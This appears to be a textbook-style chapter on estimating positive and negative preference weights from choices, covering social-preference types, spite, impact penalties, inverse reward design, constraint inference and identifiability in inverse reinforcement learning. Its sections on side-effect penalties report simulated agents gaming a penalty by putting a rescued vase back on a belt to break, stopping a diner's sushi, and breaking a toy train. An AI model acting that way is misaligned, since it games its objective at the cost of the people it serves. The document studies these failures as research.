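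The analyst has to choose the number of groups. Adding groups improves the fit even when the new ones aren't real, so Bruhin and colleagues weighed the gain in fit against how ambiguous people's group memberships became. Three groups did best in both sessions. With two groups, all the weights on the partner's payoff were positive, which hid the minority that hurt others. With four, the estimates changed significantly between February and May.

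Positive and negative values can average out to nearly zero in real data too. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted each student separately, w_behind averaged 0.018 in February but ranged from −1.39 to +0.47. In a study by Espín and colleagues, 194 users of a Spanish mentoring programme each decided whether to cooperate with a partner from their own training centre and with one from another centre. Average favouritism towards their own centre was 0.005 on a scale from −1 to +1, because 16% favoured their own centre, 16% favoured the other one and the rest treated both alike.

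Some of the users had grown up under legal guardianship, which carries a stigma in Spain. Sharing a background with more people in the room made these users less favourable to their own centre and the other users more favourable, by about the same amount. Both groups were therefore less generous when their partner was more likely to have grown up under guardianship. An analyst who estimated a single effect of similarity for all users would have found nothing significant.

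### Three types of student

Bruhin and colleagues named their three groups after the weights. The table gives the estimates for February and then for May:

| Type | Share of students | w_behind | w_ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41%, 36% | 0.159, 0.193 | 0.463, 0.494 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.065, 0.061 | 0.130, 0.095 |
| Behindness averse | 12%, 10% | −0.437, −0.328 | −0.147, −0.048 |

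In February, strong altruists would pay 86 cents to give the partner a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. After a kind move, these amounts rose to $1.59 and 45 cents. Moderate altruists would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind, and a kind move did not change these amounts.

The behindness-averse students would pay to reduce the partner's payoff when they were behind. Bruhin and colleagues report that they would pay 78 cents to reduce it by a dollar, but their own formula gives 30 cents, because a weight of −0.437 yields −0.437 / 1.437 = −0.30. The formula gives 78 cents only if the minus sign is left out. The students were still willing to pay to reduce the partner's payoff, but much less than the published figure suggests.

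It is also unclear whether to call them spiteful. Their estimated w_ahead was negative in both sessions but not significantly different from zero. If the true value is zero, they only dislike being behind and would be indifferent between (10, 10) and (10, 6).

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type, though simulations showed that their method would have found one if it existed. Earlier studies that assumed a selfish type had put about half of their participants in it. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of those people were moderate altruists who never had a cheap enough chance to help. Someone who would pay up to 15 cents to give another person a dollar looks selfish if every choice costs at least 50 cents per dollar given.

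Bruhin and colleagues found no inequality-averse type either, which may be due to the sample and the choices. The students always chose between two unequal divisions. Bruhin and colleagues cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller in which 71% of people proposed (10, 10) when the alternative was (17, 3), but only 33% proposed (9, 11) against the same alternative. They also cite a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, about two-thirds of whom disliked both being behind and being ahead. The shares of each type among the Zurich students are therefore a poor guide to the general population.

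### How far the types can be trusted

The weights of the three types did not change significantly between sessions, and 76% of the students stayed in the same type. But only 9 of the 19 students who were behindness averse in February were still in that type in May, and 8 of the other 10 had become moderate altruists. Although the group's negative weight is fairly well established, one session of choices does not reliably show who belongs to the group, so a decision that depends on whether a particular person is hostile to others should not rest on one session.

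As a tougher test, Bruhin and colleagues used the May weights to predict the same students' behaviour in other games. In ten trust games, the partner could settle for (600, 600) or trust the student, who then chose between keeping everything, (1200, 0), and being trustworthy, which gave the partner 900 at a cost to the student of between 0 and 900. Personality, demographics and cognitive ability explained 5.9% of the variation in trustworthiness. Adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%. Using each student's own weights took 640 parameters instead of 12 but did no better, at 34.3%, probably because the individual estimates picked up a lot of noise. In games about rewarding and punishing the partner, the types raised the share of variation explained from 3.5% to 26.7%.

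The negative weights predicted behavior least well. The behindness-averse type's weights, fitted in May, imply that its members would be trustworthy only about 26% of the time when being trustworthy cost nothing, since they put a slightly negative weight on the partner's payoff even when ahead. But they were very often trustworthy when it cost little, about as often as the moderate altruists. Both altruistic types punished partners who had made an unfair choice, although their fitted weights stayed positive even after unkindness. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that kindness and unfairness were more obvious in these games. If so, whether a person puts a positive or negative weight on someone else's payoff depends partly on what the other person has just done.

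### Expecting spite from others

Kazinka and colleagues used a trust game to measure the negative weight a player expects the partner to have. The player can take a safe $10 for each of them or let the partner decide. In one version, the partner can choose $20 each or take $15 and leave the player with as little as −$5. At −$5, the partner gives up $5 to cost the player $25. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the partner prefers this only if 15 − 20b > 20, which means b is below −0.25. A player who refuses to trust the partner here may expect spite.

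The player may also just dislike risk, so the researchers included rounds in which a coin flip replaced the partner's decision. They then fitted the expected b alongside the player's own envy and aversion to risk. They tested this on 243 students playing for imaginary money and 73 playing for real money. One parameter that could range from guilt to spite fitted better than two separate parameters that both had to be positive, which supports treating guilt and spite as opposite ends of one scale.

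In both samples, players with a lower expected b trusted the partner less when betrayal would cost the partner money. This mostly shows that the model fits, because expected b and the measure of trust come from the same choices. Scores on a questionnaire about feelings of persecution, a more independent check, correlated only weakly with expected b. These results don't show whether the players themselves were spiteful.

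### When nobody receives the money

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, fitted Bruhin and colleagues' model to 899 people in the United States who each made 30 choices. Some had a human partner. The others had a machine, and the researchers varied what they told people about where the machine's earnings went:

| Recipient of the partner's earnings | w_ahead | Classed as spiteful |
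|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 0.35 | 11% |
| Machine, for an uninvolved person | 0.24 | 15% |
| Machine, for its programmer | 0.25 | 21% |
| Machine itself | About 0 | 41% |
| Nobody | About 0 | 55% |

The weights make sense, since people have little reason to give up money to change a payoff that nobody receives. The final column is harder to believe. Von Schenk and colleagues report that few people in these conditions gave up money either to help the machine or to reduce its earnings, so the average of zero probably doesn't hide a spiteful majority and a generous minority. A likelier explanation is that they fitted three types to all the participants together, and none of the types was purely indifferent. People who ignored the machine's earnings still had to be assigned to one of the three, and many may have been classified as "spiteful".

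The choice of zero point produces another odd result. People's weight on a human partner's payoff was 0.10 higher after an unkind move, which looks like a reward for unkindness. But every partner who moved first was either kind or unkind, so there was no neutral move to compare with. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the 0.10 reflects general goodwill.

The weights also depend on what people believe about who gets the money. When the instructions left out where the machine's earnings went, people were about as selfish as when the machine kept its earnings. Afterwards, 42% of these participants said that nobody got the money, compared with 18% of people who had read the same instructions without playing. The players may have adopted this belief because it excused their selfish choices. Interpreting their weight of about zero as indifference to whoever owns the machine would be a mistake.

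### Fitting preferences and errors together

All these models use one consistency parameter to account for every kind of mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, add parameters for short-sighted planning, discounting, repeating the last action and choosing at random. They estimate these together with the preferences. If a small contribution to a shared fund could reflect either selfishness or poor planning, the estimated weight on other people's payoffs includes that uncertainty.

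Their data came from three language models playing social dilemmas, so the estimates are not evidence about people. But researchers can tell a language model what to value, which they can't do with human participants, and then check whether the fit recovers it. Models told to care only about reducing inequality had an average fitted inequality weight of 0.98, against a target of 1, and those told to care only about increasing it averaged −0.99, against −1. When the target was −0.5, the average estimate was −0.27, which has the right sign but is too weak. Estimating preferences and errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning.

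The model cannot represent constant spite, however. Leaving out its environmental term, its formula is

u = m[(1 − s)x + sy] − g|x − y|

where m is at least zero, s lies between 0 and 1, and g can have either sign. The weight on the other player's payoff is ms + g when ahead and ms − g when behind. These add up to 2ms, which is never negative, so at least one of them must be zero or positive. A spiteful chooser would have to show up as a lover or hater of inequality, or as someone who makes a lot of mistakes. Even for the motives it does cover, Abels and colleagues caution that fitting preferences and errors together does not guarantee a unique way of telling them apart.

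## Negative weights on damage and change

The landowner who refuses to allow a road through her wetland seems to put a negative weight on damage, but three other preferences would lead to the same refusal. She may dislike any change to her land, good or bad. She may dislike causing harm herself but feel no need to prevent it. Or she may dislike losing options, such as the chance to decide next year how to use the land.

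The four preferences come apart when the change is good or when someone or something else makes it. Suppose she faces four decisions, each with only a little money at stake:

| What she dislikes | Drain a hectare for a small profit? | Pay to restore a drained hectare? | Pay to stop a hectare drying out? | Pay to stop a drained hectare recovering by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the wetland | No | Yes | Yes | No |
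| Any change | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causing harm herself | No | No | No | No |
| Losing options | Only if she can undo it | No, if she can do it later | Only if it is permanent | Only if it is permanent |

If draining is permanent, refusing to drain fits all four preferences, and that refusal is often the only choice an analyst sees. Restoration is more informative because only someone who dislikes damage would pay for it. If a person won't pay for restoration, the analyst can ask whether she would pay to stop each of the two natural changes, using cases she could reverse later. Someone who dislikes all change would pay to stop both, and someone who dislikes only losing options would pay to stop neither. To distinguish someone who dislikes losing options from someone who dislikes causing harm, the analyst needs to ask about a hectare that is drying out permanently.

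### Penalties on impact

Designers of artificial agents often can't list everything that an agent should leave alone. Some therefore add an *impact penalty*, a negative weight on change as such:

value = task value − λ × distance from a baseline

Here λ is how much task value the designer would give up to avoid one unit of distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that could break a vase by taking a short cut and one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the detour round the vase reduces task value by 2, the omelette is worth 50 and each breakage is a distance of 1, the robot will avoid the vase and still make the omelette at any λ between 2 and 50. But at λ = 10, it would also refuse any equally large change worth less than 10, even a welcome one.

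The baseline determines which changes count. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Two of the three penalties they tried made the agent take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is an irreversible change. Penalizing departures from the starting state represents a preference against any change, including changes the agent didn't cause.

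Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. With most penalties of this kind, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the method penalises each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the method must also simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. The baseline can still fail, for example when the agent is driving on a winding road. Doing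 nothing there means a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

Distance is just as hard to define. If it only records whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all possible states:

distance = average over states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

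This penalty for losing options grows with the damage, but less than proportionally. If each of a hundred vases can be intact or broken, breaking one puts half of all the combinations out of reach, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking all hundred gives a distance of almost 1, so the penalty doesn't quite double. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

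Their best designs passed all three main tests. However, they chose λ separately for each penalty and test, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a score based on the designer's true preferences. A designer who doesn't know those preferences can't tune λ this way, so the results show what a well-tuned penalty can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations.

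*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) replaces λ with a limit on how much worse the agent may do its task to avoid side effects. The agent learns from feedback which actions people mind, such as pushing a box over a rug, and a person sets the limit. If the quickest route takes 10 minutes and the limit is 2 extra minutes, the agent looks for the least harmful route of up to 12 minutes. This limit is easier to set than an exchange rate between minutes and dirty rugs.

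A penalty on losing options also has to specify whose options count. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues simulated cooks who share a kitchen. An agent that preserved only its own options put the salt back on a high shelf, so the next cook, who was shorter, took longer to reach it. It also left traces of peanut that made cooking impossible for a cook with an allergy. An agent that valued the next cook's prospects avoided both problems. In another simulation, a very high weight on the next agent's reward lowered the two agents' average reward, because the first agent did a lot of work for little benefit.

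Penalties can also discourage help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut the share of these risky favours that caused damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

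### Inferring weights from the state of a room

An alternative to penalising all change is to find out which changes people mind. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) do this without watching anyone make a choice. They rely on the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in a room that someone uses every day, that person has probably been walking round it.

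They call this person Alice. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, each time taking either a 2-step path that breaks the vase or a 4-step path around it. With the park walkers' weight of −0.45 per step and a consistency parameter of 1, she would go around 29% of the time if she didn't care about the vase. The vase would then have a 0.2% chance of surviving all five crossings. If breaking it had a weight of −3, she would go around 89% of the time, and its chance of surviving would be 56%. An intact vase is therefore about 280 times as likely if she cares about it as if she doesn't.

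In general, the likelihood of the observed state adds up every past that could have led to it:

P(state | w) = Σ P(past | w), over all pasts that end in that state

Shah and colleagues raise this likelihood step by step. For each possible past, they take its feature counts and subtract the counts expected from someone with the current weights who started in the same place. This difference is the gradient from maximum causal entropy IRL. They then average the differences, weighting each past by its probability given the observed state. In the example, the vase is intact in every past that fits, but a weight of zero on breaking it implies that it would almost certainly be broken, so the weight has to fall. As with landowners who all give the same answer, only a prior keeps the weight finite.

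They tested the method in small simulated worlds by adding the inferred weights to a stated task that left something out. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated task and with two penalties, one on any change in the features and one on lost options:

| Test | Stated task only | Penalty on any change | Penalty on lost options | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
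| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task says so | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task doesn't say so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never came near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

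Penalizing all change can lead a robot to cause damage. In the toy train example, the robot with this penalty immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing as it ran. The inferred weights were negative for a broken train and zero for the train's position, because the position did not help explain the state of the room.

In the apple test, the basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples. The method gave a positive weight to apples in the basket, and the robot went on picking. Under both penalties, the robot left the apples alone because neither penalty could account for which changes Alice wanted. However, Shah and colleagues are not sure that robots should act on such inferences, since a robot might do an inferred task instead of the one Alice sets it.

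### Two failures

In the last test, the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. It would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so its inferred weight was close to zero and the robot walked straight through it.

The method did better when it treated Alice's starting point as unknown, because some of the possible starting points would have taken her past the vase. If half of them did so in the earlier example, an intact vase would be about 1.6 times as likely if she cared, instead of 280 times. This is weak evidence for the correct sign, but it was enough to make the robot avoid the vase in the actual test. However, this works only if we assume that Alice might have had a chance to break the vase. If she never had one, the state of the room is no evidence of whether she would mind.

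One of the weights inferred in the battery test was probably wrong, although the table shows a success. Alice had put one of two batteries in the train, and the train was running. She may have wanted the train to run or wanted fewer batteries, and the method inferred both preferences. Either preference leads to putting the other battery in the train, so the robot did what she wanted. But with the same weights in a house without a train, it might throw batteries away. Shah and colleagues scored the robot's behaviour by the true reward it earned, which doesn't detect a weight with the wrong sign if the behaviour is still right. A better test would be a room where Alice could discard batteries without powering anything.

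The method also requires a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too high, the negative weights remain fairly accurate, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. The weights on tasks become less accurate, because if Alice had 100 steps and picked only two apples, she seems not to have wanted them much.

The method also can't detect a preference that people have done nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. The robot must also know which changes happen by themselves. If it didn't know that dust settles on its own, it might conclude that Alice likes dusty vases.

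### Simulating the past in larger worlds

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead sample pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state. They train one model to guess the previous action and another to guess the previous state. From each reconstructed starting point, they simulate forwards under the current weights, then compare the feature counts from the backward and forward simulations. With hand-picked features, this reproduced the desired behaviour in every small world where the exact method had worked.

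Lindner and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robots, learning the features automatically. From a single snapshot, a running robot learned to balance on its front leg fairly well. For running backwards, a much simpler method that only rewarded resemblance to the snapshot scored higher, 12,443 against 5,730. The simple method failed at balancing and in several of the small worlds, so reconstructing the past seems to matter mainly when the present state alone doesn't make the goal obvious. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and they still assumed that a single person had shaped the surroundings. They also point out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, and then the mess is weak evidence of how clean the owner wants it.

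More meaningful outcome categories might help with cases like the battery. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes how people arrange household objects by four criteria: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach, sits with related objects and is where people would expect it. A planner that used participants' preferences over these criteria produced arrangements close to the participants' own.

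### A missing penalty as an unknown weight

The vase that Alice never came near should have had an unknown weight, but the method returned a single number close to zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the uncertainty. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but she forgets to include a penalty for lava. She only checked that the function worked on maps without lava, so the robot should not conclude that lava is harmless.

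*Inverse reward design* treats the written weights, w̃, as evidence about the intended weights, w. Let f̃ be the average feature counts that the robot produces on the training maps when it follows w̃. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β w · f̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. On maps without lava, the lava count is zero whatever she writes, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her function.

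A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still go through it. Suppose a short cut through lava saves 2, and the robot thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, so it goes round. But for the same reason, the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect asking the designer about such cases to work better.

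When a robot plans for the worst case, the zero point also affects which path it chooses. If it measures every path from path A, path A is always worth zero, and the robot takes it unless another path is better under every plausible set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring from the average feature counts on the training maps. They suspect this worked because the test maps were similar, with lava on only 5% of the squares. Their robot reliably avoided the lava on these simple maps. It did much worse when the designer based her function on the output of a classifier that could recognise only the familiar types of terrain. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of raw sensor readings that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

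### A large negative weight or a rule

The designer could also forbid lava outright. A penalty and a prohibition can produce the same behaviour on one map and different behaviour on another. The park walkers, for example, would take only about seven extra steps to avoid the flowerbed. The model predicts that nearly all of them would cross if the way round were 20 steps longer, whereas if crossing were forbidden, they would go round however far it was. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for inferring constraints instead of penalties mainly because a constraint still holds when the map and the rewards change, while a penalty may no longer be large enough.

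Choices on a single map often can't show whether people avoid an area because of a strict prohibition or a finite penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that behaviour that is optimal under a constraint is also optimal without it if the reward includes a suitable penalty. One deliberate crossing is enough evidence against a strict prohibition, but evidence against a finite penalty is harder to find because it requires people to keep going round even when the detour is very long or difficult.

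In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry start from a known reward and repeatedly add the prohibition that best explains the observed paths. Suppose all hundred walkers at site one go round the flowerbed. A model that includes only their dislike of walking predicts that 29% go round. Forbidding the flowerbed leaves going round as the only option, so the prediction rises to 100% and the log-likelihood increases by −ln(0.29) = 1.24 per walker. If the model already had a weight of −3 on the flowerbed, it would predict 89%, and the prohibition would add only 0.12 per walker.

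The analyst must decide how large a gain justifies inferring a prohibition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026; a different Shah) reports that researchers have used thresholds from 0.01 to 2 per path. The first result above would pass a threshold of 1 but not 2, so the choice of threshold can determine whether the flowerbed counts as forbidden or merely disliked.

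Their own method allows for people with different tastes who obey the same rules. They simulated ten paths by walkers who liked grass and ten by walkers who liked rocks, all of whom had to keep off water. Given the paths without labels showing which group made them, the method recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares that nobody happened to visit. Over 50 repetitions, it found 96% of the forbidden squares on average, but about 13% of the squares it marked were allowed.

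An option people passed up is better evidence of a rule if it would have earned more reward than the one they chose. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use this idea to infer constraints without observing any violations. They use an expert's safe behaviour to learn how actions change the situation locally, then simulate small variations on that behaviour that would have earned more reward. Since the expert passed these up, the method treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated control tasks, it found constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. But its main version assumes the reward is known, so if that reward leaves out something the expert merely dislikes, the method may wrongly infer a rule against it.

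*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) is less strict about actions that experts didn't demonstrate. It gives them lower values on average but doesn't rule them out, so an agent in an unsafe situation can still look for a way back to safety.

### Minimising harm and causing none

People are more willing to cause additional harm when some harm is unavoidable, which fits neither a constant weight on harm nor a strict rule against it. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, ran six studies with 2,152 people recruited online. In one study, people chose between two farming projects. Some could feed 100 families without clearing any rainforest or feed 500 by clearing one acre. For others, feeding 100 families meant clearing one acre, and feeding 500 meant clearing two. In both cases the larger project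 fed 400 more families for one more acre, so a constant weight per acre predicts the same choices. But 46.1% chose the larger project in the first case and 78.4% in the second.

Four other studies found the same pattern:

| What people could do | Chose it when they could avoid all harm | Chose it when every option did harm | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear one more acre to feed 400 more families | 46.1% | 78.4% | 1.45 |
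| Withdraw life support from one more dying child to fund cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% | 1.76 |
| Give the opposing party $1 more so that their own gets $2 more | 35.1% | 67.5% | 1.35 |
| Add half an inch to a hole in the ozone layer to feed 3 million more children | 21.6% | 61.5% | 1.76 |
| Push one more person in front of a trolley to save three more | 25.5% | 59.3% | 1.45 |

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the party donations involved real money, which the researchers paid out for people who won a raffle. The life-support result may understate the effect, because the additional death saved $60,000 in the first case and only $49,200 in the second.

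An analyst can represent this pattern with two negative weights, one on each unit of harm and one on doing any harm at all. When every option does harm, the second weight applies to all of them and cancels out. The last column therefore estimates the second weight, which is −1.45 in the rainforest study. Leaving it out would distort the weight per acre. If feeding 400 more families is worth +2, the first group's choices would then imply −2.16 per acre and the second group's −0.71.

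The second weight seems to apply to people's actions rather than to outcomes. In every version of the trolley study, someone would die whatever participants chose, yet participants were most reluctant to push when they could avoid pushing anyone. Even when a second push would save only two more people, 38.6% chose it, compared with 25.5% who would push one person to save three. A general preference for doing nothing could explain part of the trolley and life-support results, but not the rainforest or donation results, where both options required action.

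In the sixth study, 76% of people said that cutting down rainforest trees was unacceptable however great the benefits. Yet 42% of these people chose to clear an acre to build four more water-treatment plants, and 67% chose to clear an extra acre for four more plants when both options involved clearing some forest. Among everyone else, the shares were 68% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the people who called cutting unacceptable had followed a strict rule against it, none of them would have cleared the first acre, but the rule would not have favored either option when both involved clearing.

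## Why many weightings fit the same choices

Even a correct model and unlimited data can leave the weights undetermined. Suppose people follow the softmax rule, and the analyst knows their discount factor, what each action leads to and how often people take it. Several sets of weights may still fit the choices perfectly, and the same outcome may have a positive weight in one set and a negative weight in another. A weight is *identifiable* if only one value is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

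### Constants and scale

Adding the same amount to every option's value never changes a choice, which is why one-off choices need a zero point. In a sequence of decisions that never ends, adding the same amount to every step's reward also leaves choices unchanged. At δ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the value of every action.

Suppose a woman walks through a park every day, and her reward is −1 on days when she steps on a flowerbed and 0 on other days. Rewards of +4 and +5, respectively, would produce the same behaviour. The sign of any one day's reward is therefore arbitrary, but stepping on the flowerbed lowers the reward by 1 in both cases, so its weight is negative.

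The constant affects choices when people can shorten the sequence. At site one, the path across the flowerbed has 2 steps and the way round has 4. Adding 1 to the reward for each step adds 2 to the total for going across and 4 to the total for going round, so more people would go round.

The scale that the weights share with β is less of a problem for signs, because changing the scale doesn't reverse any sign as long as β is positive. The ratios between weights don't change either, so the park walkers' limit of about seven extra steps per flowerbed is the same on any scale.

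### Outcomes that always come together

At site one, everyone who avoids the flowerbed also walks two extra steps. If 90% go round, the analyst has one equation for two weights:

2w(step) − w(bed) = ln(90 / 10) = 2.20

Adding 1 to the weight per step and 2 to the weight on the flowerbed leaves the left side unchanged, so every row of this table fits site one perfectly:

| Weight per step | Weight on the flowerbed | Go round at site one | Go round at site two |
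|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.2 | 90% | 55% |
| 0 | −2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| +1.1 | 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| +2 | +1.8 | 90% | Over 99.99% |

In the first row, people dislike walking but put up with it to spare the flowers. In the last, they enjoy trampling the flowers and go round only because they enjoy walking even more. Observing a million more walkers at site one wouldn't help the analyst choose between these explanations. Observing walkers at site two would help, because going round there takes six extra steps instead of two.

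A second site where people could save four steps by crossing two flowerbeds would have added no information, because its equation, 4w(step) − 2w(bed) = 4.39, is the first equation doubled. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) expresses the general condition with a matrix. Each row is a possible path, and each column counts how often the path includes a particular action in a particular state. The values of the paths determine the separate rewards only if no column is a combination of the others. An analyst can run the same check on outcome categories before fitting any weights, using the differences in feature counts between the options.

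### Moving rewards along a path

Sequences of decisions have a further ambiguity, called *reward shaping*. The analyst picks any number Φ(s) for each state, known as its *potential*, and changes the rewards like this:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δ × expected Φ(next state)

Take the driver with medicine for the clinic, who has a discount factor of 0.9. Set Φ to −1 in the wetland and to 0 everywhere else:

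| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to wetland | −0.3 | −0.3 + 0 + 0.9 = +0.6 |
| Wetland to clinic | 2 | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Fork to ridge | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge to bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge to clinic | 2 | 2 |
| **Value of the wetland track** | −0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |
| **Value of the dry road** | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Shaping has moved some of the reward from the end of the track to its beginning. The driver now seems to enjoy entering the wetland, but each route is worth exactly what it was before.

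Kang proves that this works for any potentials and any environment. The proof has three steps:

1. Guess that shaping adds Φ(s) to the value Q of every action in state s. The soft maximum V then also rises by Φ(s), because ln Σ exp(Q + Φ) = Φ + ln Σ exp(Q).
2. Put this into the soft Bellman equation. The value of an action becomes r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δ × expected Φ(next state) + δ × expected [V(next state) + Φ(next state)]. The two terms with the next state's potential cancel, which leaves Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The guess is therefore a solution, and the equation has only one.
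3. Put the new values into the softmax rule. The factor exp(Φ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the policy stays the same.

Conversely, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that if two reward functions give the same choice probabilities, with the same discount factor and the same results of actions, they can differ only by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove this for the machine-learning version of the model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and explain it by counting. A park with 100 junctions and three ways out of each has 300 unknown rewards. The three probabilities at each junction must add up to one, so the data supply only 200 independent numbers. That leaves 100 unknowns, one potential for each junction.

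Assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of outcomes can rule out many of these alternatives. In the shaped version of the driver's rewards, helping the patient is worth 2 by the bridge and 1 by the wetland. An analyst can reject that version by assuming that helping a patient is worth the same on every route. This assumption makes the weights far easier to identify, but it could be wrong, and the analyst can't tell whether it is from the choices at the fork.

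### A reward function that fits any behaviour

The easiest way to fit a set of choices perfectly is to set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. At site one, this gives −0.11 for going round and −2.30 for crossing. Rawat and Rust call this method the "trivial estimator".

Setting each action's reward to the log of its choice probability always fits, because the exponentials of these rewards are the probabilities, which add up to one. If we assume that future states have zero value, the soft maximum in each state is ln(1) = 0, which is consistent with the assumption. Each action's value is then just its own reward, and the softmax rule returns the probabilities the analyst started with. In terms of shaping, the potential of each state is minus its original value V, which leaves every state with a value of zero.

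Since no probability is above one, every reward in this function is zero or negative, whatever the person likes. Someone who picks wild strawberries 90% of the time and otherwise walks past them gets −0.11 for picking them, but the negative sign doesn't mean that she dislikes strawberries.

An analyst can make the signs positive just as easily. Cao and colleagues show that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the analyst can pick any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce that policy and those values. If the fork at site one has a value of 3 and the end of the path has a value of 0, the rewards become −0.11 + 3 = 2.89 and −2.30 + 3 = 0.70.

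More elaborate methods don't avoid the problem. *Adversarial IRL* trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from an imitator's and trains the imitator to fool it. The classifier's score has two parts, one meant to be the reward and the other the shaping. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely, the whole score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the analyst could have estimated by counting how often the expert took each action in each state. Separating the reward from the shaping requires the further assumptions that the reward depends only on the state, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the states are sufficiently connected.

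### Testing whether a sign is settled

An analyst can determine the sign of an outcome's weight without knowing its exact value. To do this, the analyst finds the smallest and largest values of the weight among all weightings that fit the choices. If both are negative, people avoid the outcome. If one is negative and the other positive, the choices are consistent with either sign, even if the fitting software reports a single number.

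Suppose a landowner who always takes the option she values more allows a harmless road that helps one neighbour, but refuses one that helps him and damages a hectare. Then

w(help) > 0 and w(help) + w(damage) < 0

Her two choices imply that the weight on damage is below −w(help), and therefore negative. If the analyst fixes the scale by setting w(help) to 1, the weight on damage could still be anything below −1, such as −1.1 or −1,000.

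For the park walkers, the result depends on which sites and assumptions the analyst uses:

| Evidence | Smallest weight on the flowerbed | Largest weight on the flowerbed |
|---|---|---|
| Site one | No limit | No limit |
| Site one, assuming nobody enjoys extra steps | No limit | −2.20 |
| Both sites, if the observed shares are exact | −3.09 | −3.09 |
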